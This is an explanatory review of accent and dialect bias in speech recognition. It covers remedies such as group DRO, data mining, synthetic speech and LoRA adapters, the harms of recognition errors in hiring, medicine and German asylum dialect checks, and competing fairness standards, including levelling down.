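Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, ignores the shares of users and minimises the loss of the group that is doing worst:

minimise the largest, over all groups g, of (average loss on the clips of group g)

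In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight q and updates it during training:

q_g ← q_g × exp(η × loss_g), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

A group with a high loss gains weight until the model improves on it, and η sets the speed.

In Rolf and colleagues' image experiments, group DRO reduced the losses of individual groups more than importance weighting did. Both methods helped most when one group had very little training data, but allocating the training data well between groups would have helped more. Importance weighting made little difference on student and census records and worsened predictions from book reviews.

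### Group DRO on speech

Group DRO assumes that a higher loss means worse recognition. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this assumption often fails for speech. Many recognisers train with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a loss based on the total probability of all the ways to line up the text with the sound. This loss tends to be higher for longer recordings. Spanish was among the best-recognised languages in the paper's data, but it had many long clips, so group DRO gave it a large weight.

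A small difference of this kind can give one group nearly all the weight in training. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and one has a loss that stays 10 higher, only because its clips are longer. With η = 0.001, each update multiplies the ratio of its weight to the other group's by 1.01. After 500 updates, the other group has less than 1% of the weight.

Bartelds and colleagues' version compares batches of equal duration and divides each group's loss by q_g + c before updating the group's weight, where q_g is the current weight and c is a small constant, so a group that already has a large weight gains less. If two groups' losses stay at 2 and 1, ordinary group DRO eventually gives the first group all the weight, while this version with c = 0.1 settles at 70% and 30%.

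They tested both versions in 14 settings, each with six languages and at least an hour of speech per language. Ordinary group DRO raised the average character error rate (CER) in all 14 settings and the worst language's CER in seven. The new version lowered the worst language's CER in all 14 and the average in 13. Group DRO may handle accents of one language more easily than separate languages, because losses should be more comparable across accents, especially if everyone reads the same sentences.

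Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, tested group DRO on conversations in 26 accents of English. They fine-tuned Whisper and SeamlessM4T, a multilingual speech model from Meta, by training small adapters and freezing the rest of each model. They also tried a loss that combined the ordinary loss, the group DRO loss and two penalties. Each pair of numbers below gives the average word error rate (WER) across accents, in percent, and then the difference between the accents with the highest and lowest WER, in percentage points.

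| Model | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group DRO | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large | 58.3 / 114.0 | 26.7 / 30.1 | 33.3 / 37.6 | 24.1 / 30.8 |
| Whisper-small | 67.8 / 120.5 | 32.9 / 39.4 | 38.3 / 41.9 | 30.3 / 45.1 |
| Whisper-base | 65.5 / 103.6 | 38.7 / 47.9 | 44.3 / 43.0 | 33.7 / 59.8 |
| SeamlessM4T-large | 65.3 / 52.7 | 29.4 / 43.3 | 28.1 / 36.0 | 27.1 / 37.6 |
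| SeamlessM4T-medium | 67.2 / 42.5 | 40.5 / 50.8 | 26.8 / 38.2 | 29.0 / 29.0 |

For Whisper, ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement. A difference of 114 points means at least one accent had a WER of 114% or more, so fine-tuning probably helped mainly by stopping the model from inserting words.

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, group DRO alone raised the average WER for all five sizes of Whisper and widened the gap for four of them. For both SeamlessM4T models, it lowered the average WER and narrowed the gap. The paper doesn't explain why the results differ, and the CTC problem can't be the cause because these models were trained with a different loss.

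Swain and colleagues recommend the combined loss. It gave a lower average error than ordinary fine-tuning for all seven models, but it widened the gap between the best and worst accents for four of them. For Whisper-base, the average error fell by 5 points while the gap grew by 12.

### Oversampling and mining real speech

In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) tried oversampling on Amazon's voice assistant. They first had to find the people whom the recogniser served badly, without knowing anyone's accent, and they did this in two ways. In one, they selected 431 ZIP codes in which at least 75% of residents shared a census characteristic. In the other, they grouped similar voices into 50 clusters and selected the 10% of clusters where the recogniser was least confident. WER was 42% higher in the selected ZIP codes than elsewhere, and 65% higher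 in the selected clusters than in the others. The selected clusters covered about 10% of speakers, compared with 0.8% for the ZIP codes.

The researchers tested remedies only for the ZIP codes, using a different recogniser with a relative gap of 56.3%. They raised these areas' share of the training speech from 0.8% to 9%, using a stronger recogniser to transcribe the extra clips, and the gap fell to 46.2%. Giving the recogniser they were training an extra input marking each clip's group reduced the gap to 38.5% without any added speech. Combining the two methods reduced it to 40.0%.

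ZIP codes are a poor substitute for accent labels. A classifier trained to recognise the group from sound alone assigned only 40% of the added clips to it. Machine transcripts add the stronger recogniser's mistakes on an accent to the training data. Human transcripts can also be unreliable, as three transcribers all disagreed on 26% of clips from these ZIP codes, compared with 17% elsewhere.

In *Clustering and Mining Accented Speech for Inclusive and Fair Speech Recognition* (2024), Kim, Lu and colleagues at Google trained an accent classifier on Common Voice and used it to find Indian-accented speech in a YouTube collection without accent labels. They then fine-tuned a recogniser that had been trained only on audiobooks, using a similar number of clips in each run.

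| Speech added in fine-tuning | WER, Indian accents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.8% |
| YouTube, Indian accents removed | 16.2% |
| YouTube, chosen at random | 15.2% |
| YouTube, Indian accents found by clustering | 14.4% |
| YouTube, Indian accents found with accent labels | 13.7% |

Mining with accent labels reduced WER by a relative 10.0% compared with random selection. The clustering method, whose classifier had never trained on Indian accents, reduced it by 5.3%. Both gains are small compared with the drop from 36.8% to 16.2%, which required no Indian-accented speech. Most of that drop probably came from YouTube speech being much more varied than audiobooks. WER for US accents was similar in all the fine-tuned versions, partly because the researchers mixed in some US speech.

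Mining needs a large pool of recordings that already includes the accent, and a reasonable classifier, which is hard to train from a few hundred labelled clips. Even with thousands of clips per accent, the labels were unreliable. When the researchers listened to some of the clips labelled "US" that the model had placed among the Indian ones, all of them sounded closer to Indian English.

### Synthetic accented speech

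Where no such pool exists, a developer can generate speech. Halychanskyi and colleagues adapted a speech synthesiser to the voice of one Indian or Korean speaker of English, using ten clips that totalled about 36 seconds. A language model then edited the pronunciation of American sentences, for example by starting "will" with a "v" sound for Indian English, and the synthesiser generated clips of the edited sentences. The table shows WER after fine-tuning on 500 clips, averaged over three real speakers of each accent.

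| Fine-tuning clips | Indian English | Korean English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 23.4% |
| Synthetic, adapted voice only | 17.5% | 17.7% |
| Synthetic, adapted voice and edited pronunciation | 16.9% | 15.8% |
| Real | 11.4% | 12.7% |

The adapted voice alone provided 93% of the synthetic gain for Indian English and 75% for Korean English. Random pronunciation changes, made at the same rate, worked almost as well as the language model's edits for Indian English and somewhat less well for Korean. This is surprising because many of the random clips were barely intelligible. Whisper-Small had a word error rate of 47% on the Indian set and 93% on the Korean one. Even edits copied from real Indian speakers were usually less than one point better than random ones.

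Halychanskyi and colleagues conclude that synthetic clips help mainly by exposing the recogniser to varied pronunciation, and only a little by teaching it the particular accent. Some of the gain may also come from the sentences, since the synthetic and test clips used sentences from the same kind of reading list.

Synthetic clips help most when combined with a few real ones. With three real Indian clips, adding 500 synthetic clips cut WER from 19.5% to 16.8% and the standard deviation between runs from 3.1 points to 0.5. But from about eight real Indian clips (about 30 seconds of audio) or 25 Korean ones (about 90 seconds), the real clips alone did better than the mix. Fewer synthetic clips might stay useful as the number of real clips grows, but the researchers always added 500.

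Children's speech, which also has few recordings, shows a similar pattern. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, Volke and Schwarz (2026) cloned children's voices to create synthetic training data. Fine-tuning Whisper-Small lowered its WER from 19.8% to 16.4% with synthetic speech alone, 8.8% with real speech alone and 9.2% with both.

Voice conversion changes the voice in a recording but keeps the words and most of the pronunciation. Fischbach, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Low-Resource Dialect Classification Using Retrieval-based Voice Conversion*, used it to train a classifier of 20 German dialects. They converted every training clip to the same target voice and added the converted clips to the originals, so that the classifier would rely less on individual voices. With 139 young speakers, the F1 score, a measure of classification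 accuracy from 0 to 1, rose from 0.148 to 0.180. With all 574 speakers, it rose only from 0.404 to 0.412. Conversion therefore seems to help more when there are few speakers.

None of these methods adds a dialect's vocabulary or grammar. *Dialect-Robust Speech Language Models with Synthetic Pseudo-Dialect Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that does, in which a language model rewrites standard text to imitate the dialect and an ordinary synthesiser reads it aloud. The resulting speech has dialectal words but not dialectal pronunciation.

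### Adapters and low-rank updates

Fine-tuning every parameter on a few hours of accented speech can damage what a model learned in pretraining. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original matrix of weights, W₀, and trains a small correction:

W = W₀ + s × B × A

Here, s is a fixed scaling factor. In Whisper-Small, a typical W₀ has 768 × 768 = 589,824 numbers. If B is 768 × 16 and A is 16 × 768, the correction has only 24,576 numbers, about 4% as many. Training a small head on a frozen encoder, as Feng and colleagues did with their convex head, changes even less of the model.

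Bagat, Illina and Vincent (2025), in *Mixture of LoRA Experts for Low-Resourced Multi-Accent Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained a separate correction to Whisper-Small's encoder for each of six second-language accents. Each accent had just under three hours of training speech from three people. To transcribe speech, they averaged the six corrections, so the program didn't need to know the speaker's accent.

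| Training method | WER, second-language speech | WER, native audiobooks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.77% | 5.78% |
| All parameters | 12.21% | 7.90% |
| One shared correction | 12.32% | 6.32% |
| One correction per accent, averaged | 11.77% | 5.81% |

The averaged corrections did best on accented speech and barely changed accuracy on native speech. When the accent was known, giving the matching correction half the weight and splitting the rest among the other five improved results further. Using the matching correction alone was worse than averaging all six. A correction trained on three people probably picks up some features of their individual voices, and averaging weakens these.

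*Mixture of Phonetic Experts Based Low-Rank Adaptation of Conformer Models* (Dahal, Guragain and colleagues, 2026) divides the corrections by type of sound instead of accent. There are six corrections, including one for vowels and one for nasal consonants such as "m". A small network selects two to mix at each moment of speech. People with different first languages often change the same English sounds, so what the model learns from one accent can help with others, without accent labels.

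They tested it by leaving one accent out of training at a time. The base model was a small recogniser with 13 million parameters.

| Training method | Korean | Vietnamese | Average of six accents | Highest − lowest | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 29.2% | 17.9% | 20.0 points | 3.2 |
| All parameters | 7.9% | 21.8% | 12.6% | 14.6 points | 3.0 |
| One shared correction | 6.7% | 20.0% | 11.4% | 13.3 points | 3.0 |
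| Six corrections by sound | 5.2% | 18.1% | 10.0% | 12.9 points | 3.5 |

The new method had the lowest WER for every accent. The ratio of the worst accent's WER to the best accent's still rose, because WER fell proportionally more for Korean speakers than for Vietnamese speakers.

It isn't clear whether dividing the corrections by sound caused the improvement. The model that guided the choice during training identified the right type of sound only 36% of the time on accented speech. Dahal and colleagues don't report a version with six corrections and no guidance, so having more corrections might be enough. They also don't explain why the untrained model's average WER is 30.8% instead of 17.9% in their main test.

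### Examples at the time of use

Some recent models can adapt without further training. The prompt contains several recordings with their transcripts, followed by the recording to transcribe. Roll, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation*, tested this with Phi-4 Multimodal, a Microsoft model that takes both speech and text. Averaged over speakers, twelve examples (about 50 seconds of speech) cut WER by 1.2 percentage points, a relative reduction of 19.7%.

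| Speakers | WER, no examples | WER, 12 examples |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| German background | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Indian background | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| First language Hindi | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| First language Korean | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| First language Spanish | 6.5% | 5.9% |
| First language Mandarin | 7.4% | 7.7% |
| First language Vietnamese | 11.3% | 10.7% |
| Spanish speakers living in the US | 12.7% | 9.3% |

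The improvement in the last row comes mostly from one person, whose WER fell from 63.9% to 41.0%. WER for the other six speakers in that group fell from 4.2% to about 4.0%. This person also accounts for more than half of the average reduction across all 36 speakers. Without them, the average reduction would be about 0.6 points, or 13% in relative terms.

Examples helped most groups, but they hardly narrowed the gap between the best-served group, US speakers, and the worst-served, Vietnamese speakers. The gap went from 9.3 to 9.2 points, and as a ratio it grew from about 6 to 7.

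Too few examples can increase errors. A single example raised the average WER for the five first-language groups in the table from 6.5% to 10.5%, and Korean speakers had a WER of about 15% with two, four or five examples. Roll and colleagues suggest that the model first has to adapt to the unfamiliar format. With four to six examples, clips from the same speaker worked better than clips from others with the same accent, but with ten or more they worked no better. A developer could therefore store a dozen clips per accent instead of asking each user to record some.

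Training a model to use examples can make them more reliable. *Multimodal Conversational Context for LLM-Based ASR* (2026) reports that earlier speech and transcripts made recognition of Cantonese worse before the model was fine-tuned to use them, and better afterward.

*TICL* (Zheng, Yegorova and Hasegawa-Johnson, 2025) reports much larger gains. Its program makes a rough transcript, then retrieves the examples whose text is most similar. With four examples, Phi-4 Multimodal's WER on second-language English fell from 8.5% to 2.6%. But all the speakers in that collection read the same sentences, so the retrieved example may often be the test sentence read by someone else, with the correct transcript attached. Roll and colleagues excluded such matches, but Zheng and colleagues don't mention doing so. On children's stories and conversations, where exact matches should be rare, the relative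 gains were only 6% and 9%.

### Gains for the worst-served accent and costs for the majority

The studies used different models and recordings, so the sizes of the gains in this table are not directly comparable. The direction of each change is more informative.

| Remedy | Worst-served or target group | Average or majority | Accent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO instead of ordinary fine-tuning, Whisper-large (Swain and colleagues) | Gap to best accent up 7.5 points | Average WER up 6.6 points | For training |
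| Oversampling (Dheram and colleagues) | WER down 5.0% (relative) | Majority WER up 1.6% (relative) | None, but needs ZIP codes |
| Mining with labels instead of random selection (Kim and colleagues) | Indian WER down 1.5 points | US WER similar | For the accent classifier |
| Synthetic speech (Halychanskyi and colleagues) | Indian WER down 8.7 points | Not reported | To choose the sample clips |
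| One correction per accent (Bagat and colleagues) | Average of six accents down 2.0 points | Native WER up 0.03 points | For training |
| Corrections by sound (Dahal and colleagues) | Vietnamese WER down 11.1 points | Average of six accents down 8.0 points | None |
| Twelve examples (Roll and colleagues) | Vietnamese WER down 0.5 points | US WER down 0.4 points | To choose examples from other speakers |

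Amazon's gap narrowed partly because results got worse for the majority. If WER outside the chosen ZIP codes had stayed the same, oversampling would have reduced the relative gap to 48.5% instead of 46.2%, so the majority's losses account for almost a quarter of the improvement. If the chosen ZIP codes supply 0.8% of the speech, average WER must have risen by about 1.5%, although according to the paper overall accuracy did not deteriorate.

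Group DRO had a similar effect on Google's accent classifier. The standard deviation of accuracy across accents fell from 17.6 points to 9.8, and average accuracy rose from 72.4% to 73.4%. However, accuracy on US and Canadian accents fell. Sampling equally from every accent, without group DRO, had already reduced the standard deviation to 11.1 points.

In the clearest case, fine-tuning all of Whisper-Small's parameters shrank the difference in word error rate between second-language speech and native audiobooks from 8.0 points to 4.3, but more than half of that reduction came from more errors on native speech. With one low-rank correction per accent, the difference shrank only to 6.0 points, but almost all of the reduction came from fewer errors on accented speech.

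## What recognition errors cost the speakers

A wrong transcript or label can lead to extra effort for the speaker, a worse impression on other people or an unfavourable decision. Researchers have measured the effort and the impressions fairly directly, but there is less evidence on decisions. In a study of automated job interviews, second-language speakers got less accurate transcripts, but this hardly affected the scores. For medical dictation and asylum cases, there is evidence of errors but little on how those errors affected people.

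News coverage often treats these steps as one. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), for example, warns that errors on accented speech can lead to biased hiring, grading or clinical records. These outcomes are plausible, but a higher error rate alone doesn't establish any of them, because someone may correct the error or the decision may not depend on the wrong word.

### From wrong words to failed requests

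Some tasks, such as dictating an address, need every word to be right. If a recogniser has a 5% chance of getting each word wrong, and the errors are independent, the probability that it gets a ten-word address entirely right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With a 15% chance of error per word, the probability is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

| Chance of error per word | Whole answer correct | Correct within three attempts | Average attempts needed |
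|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 94% | 1.7 |
| 15% | 20% | 48% | 5.1 |

Recognition errors cluster because a passing lorry can drown out several words in a row, one wrong word makes the decoder more likely to get the next one wrong, and a wrong language label can cause errors throughout the sentence. Errors also cluster by speaker, so a speaker's second attempt often fails too.

Suppose half of the speakers have a 1% chance of error per word and the other half have a 29% chance. The average is 15%, but 47% of ten-word answers are recognized without error, compared with 20% if every speaker had a 15% chance. Nearly all of those answers come from the first half, whose answers are recognized correctly 90% of the time. For the second half the rate is 3%, so they would need about 31 attempts on average to get an answer through, and in practice they would change how they speak or give up.

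### Changing one's speech and giving up

In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) asked speakers of less represented American dialects what they do when voice technology fails. They recruited 494 people between July 2023 and August 2025 and analysed responses from the 215 who met their criteria and answered nearly all the questions. Most of the 86 participants in Atlanta were Black, and most of the 25 in Tucson were Native American. The 61 on the Gulf Coast included Black and French Creole speakers, and the 43 in Miami Beach included Hispanic and Black Caribbean speakers.

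Participants gave a spoken interview or filled in an online survey. The questions covered the technologies they used, what had gone wrong, how they had responded and how they had felt. They could tick several responses to a failure.

| Response to a failure | Atlanta | Gulf Coast | Miami Beach | Tucson | All asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the words | 87% | 75% | 84% | 84% | 83% |
| Speak more slowly | not asked | 69% | 72% | 76% | 71% |
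| Speak louder | not asked | 59% | 84% | 88% | 73% |
| Do the task by hand | not asked | 59% | 77% | 80% | 69% |
| Stop using the technology | 48% | 36% | 56% | 80% | 50% |

The Atlanta survey, an earlier version, had one broad option for changing one's speech, and 58% of respondents ticked it. One Gulf Coast participant described putting on a "white voice" for Siri. Another had learned to speak slowly and deliberately, as if to a foreigner, and found it awkward.

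Several people blamed themselves even though they believed the technology wasn't made with them in mind. A Navajo speaker in Tucson said they always wondered what they were doing wrong, and an Atlanta participant said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." Liang and Wassink don't count how many participants felt this way. The closest figure is the share who said they were self-conscious about their speech, which was 27% overall and ranged from 17% in Atlanta to 44% in Tucson.

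The last row of the table may overstate how many people stopped using voice technology. Liang and Wassink treat it as complete discontinuation, but everyone in the study also reported using voice technology regularly. The option appeared in a list of ways to cope with a failure, so many people may have meant that they gave up on that attempt or on one device. The numbers are also small, with the 80% in Tucson representing 20 people.

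The study also had no comparison group. Speakers of mainstream American English repeat themselves to voice assistants too, and the survey can't show how much less often they do it. It is good evidence of the kinds of effort people make, but weaker evidence of how unequal that effort is. An experiment by Wenzel and colleagues did compare Black and white speakers. *Lost in Transcription* (Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman, 2026) summarizes it as finding that recognition errors left Black speakers more self-conscious and with lower self-esteem than white speakers.

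About 81% of Liang and Wassink's participants expected voice technology to understand them at least 75% of the time. If that means getting every word right in 75% of ten-word requests, and errors are independent, the recogniser can get at most about 3% of words wrong. Three-quarters of participants were also willing to contribute voice recordings to improve the technology. This could ease the shortage of training data, but it would mean more work for people who already put extra effort into being understood. One willing participant also wanted to be paid, and Liang and Wassink think such contributors should be.

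### Subtitle errors and the audience's opinion

Everyone watching can see subtitle errors, whereas often only the user notices when a voice assistant fails. Kadoma and colleagues tested whether viewers think less of a speaker because of subtitle errors, using one-minute extracts from four talks by South Asian men. They used AI to give each speaker either an American or an Indian accent while keeping the face, gestures and words the same. Each of 207 American viewers watched two talks in the same accent, one with accurate subtitles and one with subtitles full of real errors from Google Meet, which had an average word error rate (WER) of 31% on these recordings.

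| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Accurate subtitles | Subtitles with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker, Indian accent | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Speaker, American accent | 3.88 | 3.43 |
| Content, Indian accent | 4.21 | 3.87 |
| Content, American accent | 4.26 | 3.80 |

Subtitle errors lowered viewers' ratings of the speaker by about 0.5 points and of the content by about 0.4. Viewers found the speaker less clear and less knowledgeable, although the speaker had no control over the subtitles.

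Viewers did not penalise the Indian accent more than the American one. The estimated difference in the speaker penalty was almost zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about a quarter of a point either way. However, listeners in a pre-test heard only a small difference between the two accents, perhaps because the American voice was laid over an Indian speaker's delivery, so a stronger contrast might have given a different result.

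Even if the penalty is the same for everyone, people whose accents produce more errors will incur it more often. How much more is unclear, because the experiment compared accurate subtitles only with very inaccurate ones. A rise in WER from 5% to 10% might go unnoticed. An earlier experiment by Seoyoung Kim and colleagues found that subtitle errors did not affect opinions of the speaker or the content. Kadoma and colleagues think their test was more sensitive because it held the speaker's appearance and delivery constant.

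### Automated job interviews

Some employers use a model to score transcripts of applicants' recorded video answers. In *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether transcription errors change the scores. They transcribed two sets of mock interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people, using four speech recognition methods and one human method, then trained and tested scoring models on each kind of transcript.

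The commercial services were significantly less accurate for some groups in nearly all the comparisons, including those between second-language speakers and others and between people of colour and white interviewees. The size of the gap varied by service. Hickman and colleagues then compared how closely the model's scores tracked the observed scores in each group, and checked whether the difference between groups' average scores grew or shrank. Neither test showed meaningful bias from the transcripts.

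One likely reason is that scoring an interview doesn't require every word. An applicant who speaks for several minutes about managing a project will use many relevant words, so the scoring model can miss some without changing its overall estimate. A model trained on machine transcripts may also learn to rely on words that speech recognition usually gets right. Errors could matter more in a short answer, or when a program searches for one specific qualification.

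These results concern averages in mock interviews, so they don't rule out a large mistake for a single applicant. The tests would also not detect bias in the human raters' scores. If the raters had marked down people with strong accents, a model that reproduced their scores would have passed.

Lin and colleagues nevertheless list the lower transcription accuracy as an example of hiring discrimination. Hickman and colleagues' own results on scores don't support that claim for this type of system. Concern is better supported when a hiring manager watches the video with automatic subtitles. Kadoma and colleagues found that subtitle errors made viewers rate the speaker lower, although they did not ask viewers to make hiring decisions.

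Spoken English tests may be more exposed to recognition errors because they assess how a person speaks. According to Lin and colleagues, test takers' first languages have a measured effect on automated scores. It can be inferred that this effect could keep some people below the threshold for a university place or scholarship.

### Medical dictation

Doctors who dictate notes may have to spend extra time proofreading for errors, and patients are at risk if nobody catches them. Lin and colleagues report that medical dictation has higher error rates for accented speech, and that the errors include wrong drug names and doses. They say such errors could harm patients, but they don't give a count of patients harmed or compare harm between doctors with different accents.

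Several things have to go wrong before a recognition error reaches a patient. When a doctor dictates "fifteen milligrams" and the recogniser writes "fifty", the patient gets the wrong dose only if the doctor misses the error when checking the note and the pharmacist or nurse then accepts the dose. WER measures only the recogniser's error, and it doesn't distinguish a wrong dose from a harmless slip.

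A higher WER means doctors have more errors to correct and miss more of them, though most of the missed errors would probably be harmless. In a 200-word note, a 5% rate gives about 10 errors and a 15% rate gives about 30. If the doctor catches nine out of ten, one error remains in the first note and three in the second.

### Dialect labels in German asylum cases

The German migration office (BAMF) has used a speech classifier since 2017 to help check where asylum seekers come from, mainly those without a valid passport. With this dialect identification assistant, called DIAS, the applicant describes a picture over the phone for about two minutes, and the software estimates the probability of each dialect, for example 85% Gulf Arabic and 10% Levantine. An official sees the result before the asylum interview.

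Germany's federal government, the Bundesregierung, has published some accuracy figures in answers to members of parliament. The 2022 figures below come from its *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*.

| Language or dialect | Training recordings | Correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Five Arabic dialects | 13,441 | about 85% |
| Farsi and Dari | 2,373 | 73% |
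| Pashto | 5,404 | 78% |

Accuracy is higher where there is more training data, but Farsi and Dari are also hard to tell apart because they are closely related. The government gave no separate figures for the Arabic dialects, although the question asked for them. Half of the Arabic recordings are Levantine and fewer than a tenth are Iraqi, so the combined figure could hide a large gap in accuracy between dialects.

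By late 2023, the rate for Arabic had risen to about 87%, according to the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*. Mrkaja's *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (2025) reports that Tobias Bocklet, the researcher who evaluates DIAS, put its accuracy at 86% in 2024, compared with almost 77% for human experts. If that comparison is fair, replacing the software with human listeners would lead to more wrong labels. Outsiders can't check it yet, because the evaluation was still unpublished as of June 2026, according to Juliane Beck's *Where Are You Really From?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

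BAMF used the software 22,947 times in the first half of 2023, so even 87% accuracy would mean about 3,000 wrong labels. In the same period, 19% of reports did not support the applicant's account. If every wrong label contradicted a truthful applicant and the software caught every false claim, about 7% of applicants would have made false claims and about 12% would have been truthful people with a wrong label. Nearly two-thirds of the reports that did not support the applicant would then be mistakes. The real share may be lower, because a wrong label doesn't always contradict the applicant's account.

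The share of unsupportive reports varies widely by nationality, as the 2022 answer from the Bundesregierung shows.

| Nationality | 2020 | 2021 | First half of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moroccan | 11% | 5% | 3% |
| Syrian | 27% | 31% | 29% |
| Sudanese | 36% | 46% | 71% |
| Yemeni | too few cases | 9% | 72% |

Some applicants may have given a false origin, so these percentages are not error rates. But DIAS has no model for Sudanese or Yemeni Arabic, so truthful speakers of those dialects probably get misleading results more often than Moroccans, whose dialect group it covers. The latest percentages may be based on very few people, since they match 12 out of 17 Sudanese and 13 out of 18 Yemenis. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain such a large jump for Yemenis. BAMF had trained the Arabic models on new data in 2021, which may have changed how they handle Yemeni speech.

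A correct dialect label can also mislead, because dialects don't stop at borders. One BAMF official gave the example of Daraa, a Syrian city near the Jordanian border, where people on both sides speak the same way. Mrkaja reports that Syrians were receiving refugee status at the time, while Germany treated Jordan as a safe country. Beck adds that people who speak minority dialects or have lived in several countries are also at a disadvantage. Manzotti, in *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers’ country of origin*, objects more basically that speech reflects where a person has lived, not their nationality, which is a legal status.

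The linguist Mark Liberman, who directs the consortium that supplied most of the training recordings, is a critic of the software. In AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software*, he calls drawing sharp lines between spoken Persian, Dari and Pashto "probably pretty much hopeless". BAMF stopped using the software for Pashto in April 2023. Nicolas Chevreux, an adviser whose clients are mostly Afghan, told Mrkaja that some reports had even listed Vietnamese.

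The government says that a DIAS report is one clue among many and can neither confirm nor refute an applicant's origin. If the report conflicts with the applicant's account, the official has to raise this in the interview, where the applicant can respond. BAMF's internal instructions, the *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren*, go somewhat further and say that the speech test can support the "verification or falsification" of the country of origin. Manzotti doubts that interviewers can ignore a report they have already read, and Beck points out that an applicant without documents may have little other evidence.

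AlgorithmWatch says the software has strongly influenced some asylum cases, but doesn't describe any. BAMF couldn't tell Beck how much weight the reports carry in decisions, and no court cases about DIAS were pending in June 2026. There is therefore a serious possibility that applicants are wrongly refused asylum because of a wrong label, but nobody has published an estimate of how often this happens.

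## When an accuracy gap is unfair

Whether an accuracy gap between two accents is unfair depends on the standard used. Some standards require equal accuracy, while others only require good accuracy for the speakers who get the most errors. The cause of the gap also matters, because a developer is more to blame for a gap that was easy to find and fix than for one that nobody knows how to close. The law offers only partial protection, since the EU's rule on representative data doesn't apply until December 2027 and US law protects accent indirectly and mainly at work.

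### Four standards and two models

Suppose a company is choosing between two speech recognition models for customers with two accents. The uneven model has a word error rate (WER) of 5% for the first accent and 12% for the second. The even model has a WER of 13% for both.

| Standard | Uneven model | Even model | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 7-point gap | No gap | Even |
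| Equal chance of a correct result (ten words, no errors) | 60% and 28% | 25% and 25% | Even |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 12% WER | 13% WER | Uneven |
| Minimum accuracy (WER of at most 12.5%) | Both accents pass | Both accents fail | Uneven |

The second standard, which researchers call equal opportunity, concerns only the people who are entitled to a favourable result. For a yes-or-no decision, Lin and colleagues define it in a way that amounts to this:

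P(accepted | entitled, accent A) = P(accepted | entitled, accent B)

In the German asylum checks, truthful applicants are the ones entitled to a supportive report, so a truthful Yemeni should have the same chance of a correct dialect label as a truthful Moroccan. Equalised odds is a stricter standard that also requires equal rates of accepting people who aren't entitled.

A transcript isn't a yes-or-no decision, so Lin and colleagues suggest counting it as a success if its WER is below some threshold. The size of the gap depends heavily on that threshold. The rates in the table are for requests with every word right, calculated as for the ten-word address. If a request still works with up to three wrong words, the uneven model's success rates are 99.9% and 97.6%, and the even model's is 96.9%. The uneven model could therefore be badly unequal for dictating addresses but nearly equal for choosing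 music.

The third standard resembles the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. By this standard, the uneven model is better by one percentage point. The fourth depends on where the company sets the limit. With a limit of 15%, both models pass for both accents. With a limit of 10%, the uneven model passes only for the first accent, and the even model passes for neither. No limit would let the even model pass and the uneven one fail, because the uneven model's higher error rate is still below the even model's 13%.

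Demographic parity, another common standard, requires the same share of favourable decisions in every group. It often conflicts with equalised odds. Suppose 80% of one group and 50% of another deserve to pass a spoken English test, and in both groups a scoring model passes 90% of those who deserve it and 10% of those who don't. The model meets equalised odds, but it passes 74% of the first group and 50% of the second. Lin and colleagues explain that the two standards can't both hold if the groups' true rates differ and the model's decisions carry any information about who deserves to pass. Whoever uses the model has to choose between the standards and give a reason.

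Comparisons of error rates also leave out people who get no transcript, because there is no output from which to calculate a WER. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) gives the example of speakers of Wolof, Igbo or Haitian Creole, whose language a system may not support. A minimum-accuracy standard can include these speakers if it counts a missing service as a failure.

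### Equality that makes people worse off

The even model makes more errors than the uneven one for both accents, so choosing it would close the gap without helping anyone. Derek Parfit named this problem the levelling down objection. It is hard to see what is good about a change that makes some people worse off and nobody better off.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many fairness methods allow levelling down, which means reducing the difference between groups by making the better-served group worse off. This can happen because researchers often measure fairness only as a difference between groups. The paper calls the result "strict egalitarianism by default", since few researchers set out to defend it. It finds that researchers don't do the measurement and reporting needed to justify levelling down in practice, and it proposes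 starting instead from the harms that people suffer.

Full fine-tuning of Whisper-Small is one milder case of levelling down in speech research. It narrowed the gap partly by adding errors on native speech, though it also reduced errors for second-language speakers. The gap alone would not have shown that accuracy had fallen for native speakers.

Equal accuracy is easier to defend when people compete. Suppose two applicants dictate their answers and the one with the cleaner transcript gets the job. The applicant with the second accent will usually lose with the uneven model but has an equal chance with the even one, and that is worth one more error in every hundred words. This argument only works if the transcript decides the outcome, and in the mock interviews that Hickman and colleagues studied, transcription errors hardly changed the scores. An employer could also stop ranking people by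 their transcripts, which would help the second applicant without making the recogniser worse for the first.

Someone asking a voice assistant for the weather isn't competing with anyone, so they don't benefit if the assistant understands other people less well. For uses like this, the levelling down objection seems decisive, and the company should choose the uneven model while it works on the 12%.

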